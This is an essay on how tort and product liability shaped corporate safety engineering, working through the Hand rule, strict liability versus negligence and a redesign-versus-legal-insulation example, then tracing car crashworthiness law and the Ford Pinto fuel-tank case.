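# How industries made to pay for harm changed their safety engineering, and what this suggests about AI developers

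## Two ways a firm can respond when it must pay for harm

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever injured them, and product liability is its branch for the makers and sellers of defective products. Both were weak against American industry for decades, and carmakers, chemical companies and cigarette makers paid for little of the injury and illness their products caused. During the twentieth century, courts widened the grounds for suing, Congress passed a cleanup law for hazardous waste, and plaintiffs' lawyers learned to bring claims by the thousand. By late 2026, AI developers face the same kinds of claims, and the record of these older industries is some of the best evidence on how they might react. That evidence is hard to interpret because a firm can reduce what it pays either by causing less harm or by arranging to pay for less of the harm it causes.

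### The harm a firm leaves to others

A chemical plant owner who doesn't replace a leaking tank saves the price of a new one, but fishermen downstream lose their catch. Economists call the fishermen's loss an external cost because it falls on people who didn't make the decision that caused it. If the law makes the owner pay for that loss, the owner has internalized the harm, and replacing the tank may become cheaper than letting it leak.

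In theory, customers have more power than the fishermen, because buyers who knew every risk would pay less for a dangerous product, and its maker would lose money by selling it. But buyers mostly do not know the risks. In *Products Liability*, Geistfeld (1997) describes a hypothetical unsafe product that doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Consumers could use it for a very long time before learning this from their own experience. Product liability therefore matters most, as Hylton argued in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability* (2013), for goods that are obviously useful but have hidden risks.

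Strangers harmed by a firm cannot respond by buying from a competitor, because they are not its customers. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the economists Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is not worth its cost for many widely sold goods, partly because each dollar that reaches a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. But they find a stronger case for liability when the victims are strangers, such as homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes.

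### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand rule

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for the harm it causes only if it took less than reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

The best-known answer to what counts as reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944, the barge Anna C's mooring lines failed in New York's crowded wartime harbour, and it drifted into a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank with its cargo of flour. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame.

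Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner has a duty to take those precautions when B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no numbers into the formula and held only that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

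Economists later turned the idea into a simple model, which *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out. A firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident that does harm h. The best level of spending for society, x*, minimizes the total x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability the firm pays h after every accident, so its own costs are also x + p(x)h, and it chooses x*. Under negligence, suppose courts set the standard of care at x*. If the firm spends less, it must pay for its accidents and its total costs rise. If it spends more, it gains nothing, so it again chooses x*.

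Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of the activity that causes harm. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) illustrates this with taxis. Careful drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence they owe nothing for those accidents, so fares leave out the cost and people take too many rides. Under strict liability they must pay, so fares rise and people take fewer rides. Courts also need less information under strict liability, since they only have to observe the harm. Under negligence they must work out how much care the firm should have taken and how much it took.

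Product law mixes strict liability with negligence. Courts often describe a maker's liability for defects as strict, but a plaintiff who alleges a design defect, a danger built into every unit, usually has to point to a safer feasible design. This requirement brings back Hand's comparison between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it would prevent.

### A redesign against a legal programme

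This assumes that firms do pay. In *Corporate Behavior and the Social Efficiency of Tort Law*, Siliciano (1987) criticized scholars for treating an untested model as a description of the world. He pointed out that limited liability and bankruptcy let companies legally avoid paying claims. He also cited a RAND study of nine manufacturers with good safety reputations, which concluded that the tort system gave them only an "indistinct signal" about what to do.

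When a firm may or may not have to pay for the harm it causes, it can respond in two ways. Safety investment is spending that lowers the chance or size of the harm. Legal insulation is spending or conduct that lowers what the firm pays for a harm without lowering the harm, such as using contract terms that bar lawsuits or campaigning for a statute that shields the industry.

Suppose a firm sells a product with a 10% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. Liability is strict, but victims do not always sue or win, so the firm expects to pay for 60% of harms. A redesign costing $4 million a year would cut the chance of harm to 4%. A legal programme costing $1 million a year would cut the share of harms the firm pays for to 20%.

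| The firm's choice | Chance of harm | Chance of paying | Expected payment | Spending | Cost to the firm | Cost to society (harm plus spending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 60% | $6.0m | $0 | $6.0m | $10.0m |
| Redesign | 4% | 60% | $2.4m | $4.0m | $6.4m | $8.0m |
| Legal programme | 10% | 20% | $2.0m | $1.0m | $3.0m | $11.0m |
| Both | 4% | 20% | $0.8m | $5.0m | $5.8m | $9.0m |

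The redesign prevents $6 million of expected harm a year for $4 million, so it passes Hand's test and is worth its cost to society. But the firm has only a 60% chance of having to pay for the harm, so the redesign saves it $3.6 million, which is less than the redesign costs. The firm would buy the redesign only if its chance of paying were above two thirds, because two thirds of $6 million is $4 million.

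The legal programme costs the firm $1 million and saves it $4 million, so it is the firm's best choice even though it is the worst one for society. It also undermines the financial case for the redesign, which saves the firm only $1.2 million a year once the chance of paying falls to 20%. An engineer could have made that case when the chance was 70% but no longer can, although the product is just as dangerous.

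If the firm has only $50 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so it treats a $100 million judgment as a $50 million one. The redesign then saves it at most 6% of $50 million, or $3 million, even if payment is certain, so the firm never buys it. Firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause are called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows formally that they take too little care and also enter dangerous businesses they should stay out of.

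A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes is under-deterred for a different reason from one that escapes suit. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object to writers who treat the two as one, and the remedies are different. Shavell notes that if firms pay for only a fraction q of the harms they cause, courts can restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/q. If q is 60%, a $100 million award becomes about $167 million, and the redesign is then worth buying if the firm has no cheaper way to avoid paying. Raising the award does not increase the incentive for a firm that already could not pay $100 million.

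The multiplier does not stop the firm from choosing the legal programme either. If courts keep the award at $167 million while the firm lowers its chance of paying to 20%, the programme costs the firm about $4.3 million a year in total, against $8 million for the redesign. A multiplier can correct for cases where a firm escapes liability by chance, but it works badly when the firm spends money to escape liability, unless courts find out about the spending.

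A negligence rule makes the redesign more attractive. If the redesign satisfies the court's standard of care, the firm owes nothing for the accidents that remain. Its total cost is then $4 million, compared with $6 million if it does nothing. It would buy the redesign if its chance of having to pay for harm were above 40%, and even the firm with $50 million would buy it above 80%. Shavell describes this as a sharper incentive, since due care removes liability altogether instead of making it less likely. However, the incentive depends on courts recognizing due care, and the $1 million legal programme is still cheaper than the redesign.

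An insurer can pay for harm when the firm cannot. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance leads firms to take the right level of care if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. If insurers cannot, compulsory insurance removes whatever incentive firms had to take care. Geistfeld reports that a US Commerce Department study of the 1970s found that liability premiums rarely reflected how risky a manufacturer's products were.

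### Acting before the harm

Liability applies after someone has been hurt, and it prevents harm only to the extent that firms expect to pay. A safety inspector can act earlier, by ordering a firm to replace a faulty valve that hasn't injured anyone, and the order binds a firm with $50 million in assets as much as a richer one.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits a case like a delivery van hitting a pedestrian, because the driver knows the road, the victim knows who did it, and the company can probably pay. It is poorly suited to a solvent that causes cancer twenty years later.

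To require the redesign in the worked example, a regulator would have to know that it exists and what it would achieve, and the firm's engineers will usually know that first. A firm that obeys the rules also pays nothing for the harm that remains, so regulation does little to limit how much of a dangerous activity firms carry out. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

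Governments have mostly combined liability with regulation, which makes their separate effects hard to identify from the history. If an industry faced new lawsuits, new regulators and newly worried customers within a few years, any of these may have made it safer.

### What a firm writes down

Much of the evidence a lawsuit needs is in the defendant's files. In American civil cases, each side must hand over relevant internal documents at a stage called discovery, but attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice. The underlying facts can still be proved by other means, but a company can pass sensitive work through its lawyers to try to keep it out of court, as the cigarette makers did.

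Legal discovery can help safety because a manager who knows that a jury may one day see a warning from the test laboratory has a reason to act on it. But discovery also gives the manager a reason to prefer that nobody write the warning.

The second reason is well founded. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a car accident to judge, and varied whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Jurors were more likely to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter, when the company had systematically compared risks and costs. Even a sound analysis gave the company no protection. Companies that put a higher value on a human life in their calculations had to pay more, because, as *Corporate Risk Analysis* explains it, jurors used the number as an anchor for their awards. These were scenarios and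 not trials, but a company lawyer would conclude from them that a firm may be punished for putting in writing the comparison of B with P times L that the negligence rule calls for.

Firms can also avoid learning P. People who sue over a slow-acting poison must bring scientific evidence that the product caused their illness, and usually only the maker is in a position to do the research. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that a maker that does no research can generally avoid liability, while one that tests voluntarily may produce the evidence used against it. She reported that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research available, and thought that manufacturers were making a rational choice. Research can also be missing for other reasons, such as cost, so the figure is consistent with her argument but doesn't prove it. Wagner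 (2004) extended the argument to regulation, which can also burden firms that study their own hazards and spare those that don't.

### Telling the two responses apart

No company publishes its chance of having to pay for harm, and few will say that a measure is meant to protect them from liability. Asking four questions about each industry helps distinguish measures that reduce harm from those that only reduce the chance of paying for it.

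**Did the product or the process change?** Outsiders can check whether a car has a collapsible steering column or a storage tank is sealed. Warnings are harder to classify, since the same label may both prevent an accident and help the firm defeat a legal claim. Withdrawing a product is also hard to classify, because it reduces harm without producing a safer design. Viscusi (2012) reports in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that moderate liability costs are associated with more research and development, while very high costs are associated with less.

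Engineers can change a design without reducing harm, and a company can improve its own accident record by handing dangerous work to a contractor. To show whether harm fell, the count has to include injuries wherever they occur, not only those on the company's own record.

American motor-vehicle deaths fell from 33.38 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008, and Viscusi finds no apparent link between accident trends in general and the surges in liability costs. This is a good reason not to credit lawsuits with the whole improvement, but they may still have contributed, because a long decline with many causes can hide the effect of one of them. Comparisons of similar firms or places under different liability rules are better evidence.

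**Did the firm come to know more or less about the hazard?** The table assumes the firm already has a redesign available. In practice, somebody had to notice the danger, test it, write it up and persuade a superior to pay for a fix. If a legal programme teaches staff to stop testing or to stop writing things down, the next redesign never comes up for a decision, and the effect may not appear in accident figures for years.

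## Cars, 1916 to 1981: from blaming the driver to designing for the crash

### Who could sue a carmaker

In 1911 a wheel came off Donald MacPherson's new Buick at 15 miles an hour, and MacPherson, a gravestone dealer in upstate New York, was hospitalized. He sued Buick for failing to inspect the wheel. Buick replied that it had sold the car to a dealer and owed him nothing. The defence was plausible because courts then generally let buyers sue only the party they had bought from, a rule called privity of contract. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo and New York's highest court refused to apply it. As Time later summarized the ruling, a maker could be liable even to people it had never dealt with if its product was "reasonably certain to place life and limb in danger when negligently made".

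MacPherson still had to prove negligence, and the maker usually held the evidence. Carmakers also protected themselves with a standard warranty that promised to replace defective parts and excluded every other claim. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce that exclusion in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), after the steering failed on a new car and the buyer's wife crashed into a wall. She recovered from the dealer and Chrysler without proving negligence, although she was not a party to the contract.

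The California Supreme Court soon removed the need for a contract altogether. William Greenman was using a power lathe his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out and hit his head. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the court held that a maker is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone.

In all three cases a defect in the product caused the accident. But many people died in cars that had worked properly until the crash, and it was far from clear that the makers owed those people anything.

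### Drivers and the "second collision"

Most people thought drivers were responsible for crashes. According to *1978* (2006), a chapter in an engineering ethics textbook, the car industry heavily influenced the safety organizations of the time, which taught that safety meant careful driving. Carmakers fitted no safety door locks until 1955, although doors came open in 42% of serious crashes.

Philo (1965), in *Automobile Products Liability Litigation*, argued that "Drive Safely" had become the country's entire safety philosophy because the law protected manufacturers from suit. People had little reason to collect evidence about dangerous vehicles if it could not win a case. Philo was a Detroit plaintiffs' lawyer with an interest in the argument, but some officials and engineers had also begun to doubt the slogan. The head of the federal highway agency said in 1963 that most drivers were driving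 as well as anyone could reasonably expect, so the road and the vehicle had to improve. Kenneth Stonex, a safety engineer at General Motors, wrote in 1961 that his predecessors had tried to prevent accidents but had not provided safeguards for when they happened.

In *Automobile Design*, Nader (1965) explained to trial lawyers the distinction between the first collision, when the car hits something, and the second, when its occupants hit the inside of the car. A driver's mistake may cause the first collision, but the car's design largely determines how badly the second injures people. Researchers at Cornell University had collected injury reports for more than a decade and identified the parts that did the most harm: the steering assembly, door latches that failed, the instrument panel, the rearview mirror, seats that broke loose and the windshield.

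An engineer can reduce those injuries by giving the body more distance to stop. If a person moving at speed v slows steadily to rest over a distance d, the deceleration is v²/2d. A driver who hits a rigid steering column at 30 miles an hour and stops within an inch decelerates at about 360 times the acceleration of gravity. If the column collapses by eight inches as it slows him, the deceleration is about 45 times gravity. Padding on a dashboard works the same way over a shorter distance, and also spreads the force over more of the body. A roof has to resist crushing so that the occupants keep their space when the car rolls over. A fuel tank needs room around it for the car to crumple, and no sharp parts nearby.

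Little of this was new in 1965. Ford's 1956 "Lifeguard" package included a deep-dish steering wheel, safety door latches, a padded dashboard and seat belts. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year with new styling and a more powerful engine, and many in the industry concluded that safety features did not help sell cars.

Nader described a South Carolina lawsuit that showed how a second-collision case could be argued. A 17-year-old girl was riding in a 1949 Ford when it hit another car at 20 to 25 miles an hour. The impact threw her against the gearshift lever, which went through its thin plastic knob, pierced her spinal cord and left her paraplegic. Her lawyers blamed the lever's design for her injury, not for the crash. They showed that Ford had used a knob twice as thick in its 1951 model and that other makers had designed shorter levers with collars to hold the knob in place. The jury found against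 Ford.

### Evans, Larsen and the duty to design for a crash

Appeal judges were harder to persuade. In 1964 the driver of a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon died when another car hit it broadside. His family's lawyers argued that the wagon's X-shaped frame gave too little protection in a side impact. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the company had no duty to protect him. The judges accepted that makers could foresee collisions, but said that colliding was not part of a car's "intended purpose". They noted that makers also know people sometimes drive into water, yet nobody expects them to fit pontoons. They said that any requirement to make cars safe in a crash should come from legislators.

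In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the federal appeals court in St. Louis disagreed. Erling Larsen had been driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove its steering mechanism back into his head. He blamed a rigid steering shaft that began ahead of the front tyres, where a frontal impact would push it straight at the driver. The judges reasoned that collisions are a frequent and inevitable result of ordinary driving, citing an estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are at some time in a crash that injures or kills someone. The comparison with pontoons failed because few cars end up in lakes.

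*Larsen* required carmakers to take reasonable care to avoid subjecting occupants to an unreasonable risk of injury in a crash, though it did not require a crash-proof car. Lawyers call this duty crashworthiness. The maker owed damages only for the injury that the bad design added. If a driver would have broken two ribs in any well-designed car, but a rigid steering column crushed his chest, the maker would pay for the crushed chest and not the ribs. To prove this extra injury, the plaintiff had to show what a better design would have done, so lawyers on both sides now needed crash engineers.

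Product liability is mostly state law, so neither appeals court could settle the question for the country. Hoenig and Werber (1971), in *Automobile Crashworthiness*, listed many decisions that followed *Evans*. In one, a Mississippi passenger had hurt his knee on a heater knob under the dashboard. In another, a Wisconsin judge said that anyone who bought a small Volkswagen must have known how it would fare in a collision with something heavier. Hoenig and Werber thought that *Larsen*'s approach would turn carmakers into insurers and leave juries to decide technical questions that belonged to regulators.

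The second objection is stronger, because a jury considers one crash but a designer has to plan for all of them. Moving a fuel tank away from the rear, for example, may expose it to a blow from the side. In *Self v. General Motors Corp*, a case about fuel tank placement, a judge agreed that "a lawsuit is a poor way to design a motor vehicle" and added that no place on a car is truly safe for 20 gallons of gasoline. But the objection was about who should decide, and it doesn't show that designers were already choosing well.

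Courts gradually came to follow *Larsen*, and in 1977 the Chicago court overruled *Evans* in a case about a truck's fuel tank. The driver's conduct still mattered. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff's own fault could reduce his award even when the maker was strictly liable.

### What the 1966 act required and what lawsuits changed

Congress acted before the courts had settled the question. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Nader attacked the car industry, and General Motors' Corvair in particular. General Motors hired detectives to discredit him, then apologized publicly and paid $425,000 to settle his privacy suit. With road deaths approaching 50,000 a year, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. It required federal officials to issue the first safety standards by the end of January 1967. The National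 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now enforces them.

Congress also provided that a carmaker who met a federal standard could still be liable under state common law. The U.S. Supreme Court later decided how far that clause went, but throughout this period carmakers faced both regulators and juries.

| Part of the car | Change in design | Federal requirement took effect | What litigation had established |
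|---|---|---|---|
| Steering column | Collapses under load and stays clear of the driver | January 1968 | *Larsen* recognized a duty in March 1968 |
| Dashboard | Padding and fewer hard projections | January 1968 | Courts were divided |
| Roof | Resists a minimum crushing load | September 1973 | Most courts had followed *Evans* up to 1971 |
| Fuel system | Limits leakage after a 30 mph rear impact | September 1976 | Several suits over tank fires, with mixed results |

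The dates make it hard to credit lawsuits with the most important of these changes. General Motors put collapsible steering columns in its 1967 models, which went on sale a few months after the company won *Evans*. It expected federal standards, and the government had already begun to require such features in the cars it bought. Fear of future suits may also have contributed. But no appeals court had yet imposed the duty that *Larsen* later recognized, and by January 1968 every maker had to comply with the federal standards regardless of how courts ruled.

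Regulation also gave companies a chance to shape the test they would have to pass. In 1971, NHTSA proposed pressing a plate onto one front corner of a car's roof, then the other. In documents collected by the advocacy group Public Citizen, General Motors recommended a larger plate, 30 by 72 inches, and crossed out the second test. A larger plate puts less pressure on the pillar beside the windshield. The final standard used a plate of that size and tested only one side.

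The best early evidence that suits changed designs comes from defects that caused accidents. The front cross member of the 1961 Pontiac Tempest could catch on railroad tracks and manhole covers. General Motors faced more than 150 suits over it within two years, and Philo reports that the company redesigned the part before the model year ended. But engineers would have learned of the problem from the accidents even without the suits. The Corvair is a weaker example. Lawyers brought more than a hundred suits claiming that its rear suspension made it slide and roll over, and General Motors changed the design. A later federal investigation, however, rejected Nader's claim that the car's structure made it uncontrollable.

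### The Pinto's fuel tank

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968, the year of *Larsen*, to compete with the Volkswagen Beetle and Japanese imports. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president, wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. He also wanted it quickly, so Ford allowed about 25 months from conception to production instead of the usual 43, and toolmakers started work before engineers had finished testing.

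The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) gives the fullest official account of why the Ford Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable. European and Japanese makers preferred to put a small car's tank above the rear axle. Ford's stylists settled the Pinto's shape first, and Ford put the tank behind the axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space between the axle and the bumper. The rear also lacked the reinforcing rails (hat sections) that Ford used in its overseas cars. The differential housing, which holds the gears that drive the rear wheels, sat just ahead of the tank and had a flange and a row of exposed bolt heads. A rear impact pushed the tank forward onto the bolts.

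Because the judges were reviewing a verdict for the plaintiffs, they resolved every conflict in the evidence against Ford. Some of their description is disputed. For example, they called the bumper flimsier than any other American car's, but *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites a prosecution expert's testimony that several competitors' bumpers were about as bad. Ford also had a practical reason not to put the fuel tank above the axle, where it took up luggage space and was hard to fit in a hatchback.

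Ford's own crash tests are harder to dismiss. Regulators had proposed that 1972 cars should leak no significant amount of fuel when driven backwards into a fixed barrier at 20 miles an hour, and that cars built from 1973 should meet the same standard at 30. When a moving barrier hit Pinto prototypes at 21 miles an hour, the tank was pushed forward and punctured, and it leaked. When a production Pinto hit a fixed barrier at the same speed, the filler pipe tore out of the tank and a bolt head punctured the tank. In at least one test, fuel entered the passenger compartment through split seams.

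Engineers also tested cars that did not leak. In early 1971, a few months after the Pinto went on sale, they estimated what several changes would cost.

| Change | Estimated cost per car | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene shield between tank and differential housing | $0.22 | A car with a similar plastic baffle kept its tank intact |
| Two side rails to stiffen the rear | $2.40 | No leak at 21 mph into a wall |
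| Polyurethane foam between an inner and an outer tank | $5 | No result reported |
| Rubber bladder reinforced with nylon, inside the tank | $6 | No leak at 26 mph into a wall |

The account of the baffle test comes from *Pinto Madness* (1977), the Mother Jones article that made the case famous. It reported that in eleven crash tests before the launch, only three cars kept their tanks intact, and all three had added protection. CaseBriefsCo's summary of the appeal, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, puts most of the available remedies at $5 to $15 per car. Some were less practical than others, and witnesses disagreed about whether the bladder was feasible.

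Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that top management approved the car knowing about the danger and the cheap remedies. Copp was also a major source for the magazine article, so the two accounts are less independent than they look. Ford's own files provide separate evidence. A confidential memo of October 26, 1971 recorded that the 1973 and later models would get no additional fuel-system improvements until "required by law". Ford did add hat sections to the 1973 model, but the memo is unusually direct evidence that it would take a legal requirement to get the remaining changes made.

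Ford had some reason to discount lawsuits at that point. Hoenig and Werber published their long list of victories for carmakers in September 1971. A New Jersey judge had dismissed a claim by people burned when their Corvette's fuel tank exploded after a rear impact, although General Motors lost a similar Corvette case at trial in California, *Badorek v. General Motors*. By the reasoning of the previous section's worked example, Ford's chance of paying for a fire was low enough to weaken the financial case for even a cheap redesign.

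### The verdict and the recall

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving her six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw beside her. The carburettor float had soaked up gasoline and sunk, which flooded the engine. The car stalled in the middle lane, and a Ford Galaxie braked but hit it at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. According to the plaintiffs' expert, the differential housing punctured the tank and fuel sprayed into the car through gaps in the floor. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns over his whole body and lost parts of several fingers and his left ear.

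The impact was faster than the speeds at which the cheapest changes had passed tests, so rails or a shield alone might not have saved the occupants. According to the appeal opinion, a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would together have cost $15.30 per car and protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

In February 1978, after a six-month trial, a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and awarded Gray's family $559,680. Grimshaw accepted a reduction in punitive damages to $3.5 million after the trial judge said he would otherwise order a new trial. Both sides appealed, and in May 1981 the appeals court upheld the reduced award, finding that Ford's management had shown "callous indifference to public safety".

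By the time of the verdict, Ford had changed the car. The 1977 Pinto, which went on sale in 1976, was the first with a protected tank, because the federal fuel-system standard, Standard 301, now included a 30-mile-an-hour rear impact. *1978* describes how Ford helped delay that standard for eight years. Ford's representatives argued first that fires were a minor problem, then that rear-end collisions were rare, and then that the impact killed people before the fire did. Each argument led regulators to commission more research. This account relies heavily on *Pinto Madness*, but if it is right, Ford's spending on lobbying let it sell the unprotected design for several more years.

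The older cars were still on the road. In May 1978, NHTSA reported that 1971–1976 Pintos could catch fire when a full-size car hit them from behind at closing speeds of 30 to 35 miles an hour. In June, Ford announced a recall of 1.5 million Pintos and nearly identical Mercury Bobcats. It fitted a longer filler pipe, a better seal and polyethylene shielding for the tank. The estimated cost was $20 million after taxes, or about $13 per car.

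*Driven to Safety*, a plaintiffs' lawyers' account of how litigation improved cars, uses the Pinto cases as a main example. The protected tank of 1977 is better evidence of the effect of regulation than of lawsuits. But lawsuits did contribute to the recall, mainly by uncovering information. Lawyers preparing cases against Ford passed material to the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, which petitioned NHTSA to investigate and supplied information to the magazine. NHTSA's investigators then cited product liability suits as part of their evidence that the leaks were a serious hazard.

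In August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Pinto in Indiana, and three teenage girls died in the fire. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. Ford failed to get the indictment dismissed, but Epstein recounts that it got the trial moved to a town about fifty miles away because of local hostility. Ford's lawyers persuaded the jury that the Pinto had been standing still, which meant the impact speed was much higher than prosecutors claimed. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

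### What Ford's memo calculated

The best-known document in the case is a 1973 Ford memo that compares the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives saved. Ford assumed that a change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires.

| Benefit | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0m |
| Burn injuries prevented | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1m |
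| Vehicles saved | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5m |
| **Total benefit** | | **$49.5m** |
| **Cost** | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | **$137.5m** |

In the version most people know, Ford calculated that paying burn victims would be cheaper than spending $11 on each car. *Pinto Madness* presented this calculation as the reason Ford left the Pinto's tank unprotected. The *1978* chapter also describes the memo as an analysis of whether to redesign the Pinto.

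Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that this was wrong. Ford wrote the memo for NHTSA, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, and the memo did not cover rear-end collisions. Its figures covered all the cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year, whoever made them, so the total was 12.5 million vehicles. Ford built only a little over two million Pintos in the model's first six years. By 1973 the Pinto had been on sale for three years, so the memo could not have guided its original design. The blog Overlawyered has helped publicize Schwartz's correction in *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*.

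The memo compared the total cost of the harm with the total cost of the precaution, regardless of who bore them, as Learned Hand had described. It did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. Its value of $200,000 per death came from NHTSA, whose figure was $200,725. More than 85% of that was lost earnings and other lost productivity, and only $10,000 was for the victim's pain and suffering. With the other figures unchanged, the safety rule would have been worth its cost if a life had been valued at about $690,000. Critics can reasonably object to the low value and to a company using it to argue against a safety rule, but that is different from accusing Ford of planning to let customers burn because settlements were cheap.

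Just before *Grimshaw* went to the jury, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* that juries could judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. This gave carmakers a legal reason to make such comparisons themselves, though jurors tend to punish companies that write them down.

Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was exceptionally dangerous. *Pinto Madness* had blamed it for 500 to 900 burn deaths, while NHTSA's investigators knew of 27 deaths in rear-end crashes with leaks or fires, and 24 non-fatal burn injuries. According to figures that prosecutors did not contest at the Indiana trial, there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. In 1975 and 1976, the Pinto's overall death rate was below the average for subcompacts. Competitors had weak fuel systems too. The Insurance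 Institute for Highway Safety's *Status Report* (1973) described tests in which six pairs of new cars were crashed front-to-rear at 36 to 40 miles an hour. All six cars that were hit leaked, including the Pinto, and a Toyota Corona caught fire spontaneously.

The Pinto does look worse, though, on deaths in rear-end fires, the danger at issue. A Ford analysis covering 1975 to 1980 found that its rate of such deaths was about a fifth higher than that of other small cars, 2.74 against 2.24. The comparison is rough, since the Beetle had its engine, not its fuel tank, at the back, and later Pintos already had protected tanks.

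The popular account is wrong about the memo and probably greatly overstates the number of deaths, but Ford knew from its own tests that the tank punctured at low speed, and it chose not to use cheap remedies. The memo's prices can be used to check whether those remedies were worth their cost. At $200,000 a death and $67,000 a burn injury, the harm that NHTSA knew of comes to about $7 million, or roughly $3.50 for each of two million cars, so the $15.30 package fails Hand's test. If each death and injury is instead valued at what the *Grimshaw* jury awarded in compensation, the harm is about $38 per car and the package passes easily, although Grimshaw's burns were far worse than most. The side rails, at $2.40, pass even at the lower prices if they would have prevented 70% of the harm. The plastic shield, at 22 cents, had to prevent only about 6% of it, and Ford put shields of the same material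 on the older cars in 1978.

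## Cars, 1983 to today: attempts to measure what liability achieved

Ford's conduct over the Pinto shows how one company weighed lawsuits against the cost of a redesign, but not whether liability made American cars safer overall. Researchers began studying that question in the early 1980s. Some asked the companies, others traced the history of particular defects or looked for an effect in national statistics, and a few ran experiments with mock jurors.

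### What safety officials told RAND

George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product-safety officials at nine large manufacturers for RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983), the study Siliciano cited. They concluded that liability influenced design decisions more than any other outside pressure, but the officials could rarely learn from a lawsuit what to change. Morrow's *Technology Issues and Product Liability* (1994) repeats their main finding that the law requires engineers to make safe products but doesn't specify how to do so or how safe the products must be.

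Regulations give engineers more specific requirements than lawsuits do. The federal fuel-system standard gave Ford's engineers the speed and direction of the impact and a limit on leakage. In *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry* (1994), Babcock, a General Motors lawyer, contrasted this with six imaginary suits over a car with its fuel tank near the rear. Three plaintiffs win, one by arguing that the tank belonged on the left, one that it belonged on the right, and one that either side would have been acceptable. Three others make the same arguments to different juries and lose. Babcock asked what design rule an engineer could take from these verdicts, and said that regulation affects design far more than lawsuits do. But all six plaintiffs objected to a tank near the rear, so an engineer would at least learn that this position attracts suits.

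The officials who spoke to RAND and Babcock disagreed about whether lawsuits or rules matter more, and both had a stake in the answer. A product-safety official has a reason to stress the threat of lawsuits because it justifies the department, while a carmaker's lawyer would benefit from calling them useless. Cars are also more heavily regulated than most products, which leaves less for lawsuits to add.

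Even a vague threat of liability can change how engineers work. Morrow describes "defensive design", in which engineers work through possible failures and worst cases, and a team of specialists reviews the product's whole life. This is an investment in safety if it leads to better products, but interviews alone cannot establish that it did.

### Graham's case studies

For *The Liability Maze* (1991), edited by Peter Huber and Robert Litan, John Graham of Harvard studied what companies had done about five safety issues: the Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions that could slip out of park, the roll bar on the Jeep CJ, air bags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. He asked whether the threat of liability had been necessary for each improvement or had only contributed to it.

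Graham found no case in which liability had been necessary for a safety improvement. According to Polinsky and Shavell's account of his results, manufacturers responded mainly because they feared for their reputation with customers and because regulators pressed them. He accepted that liability might have been enough on its own to produce some of the improvements, or might have sped them up.

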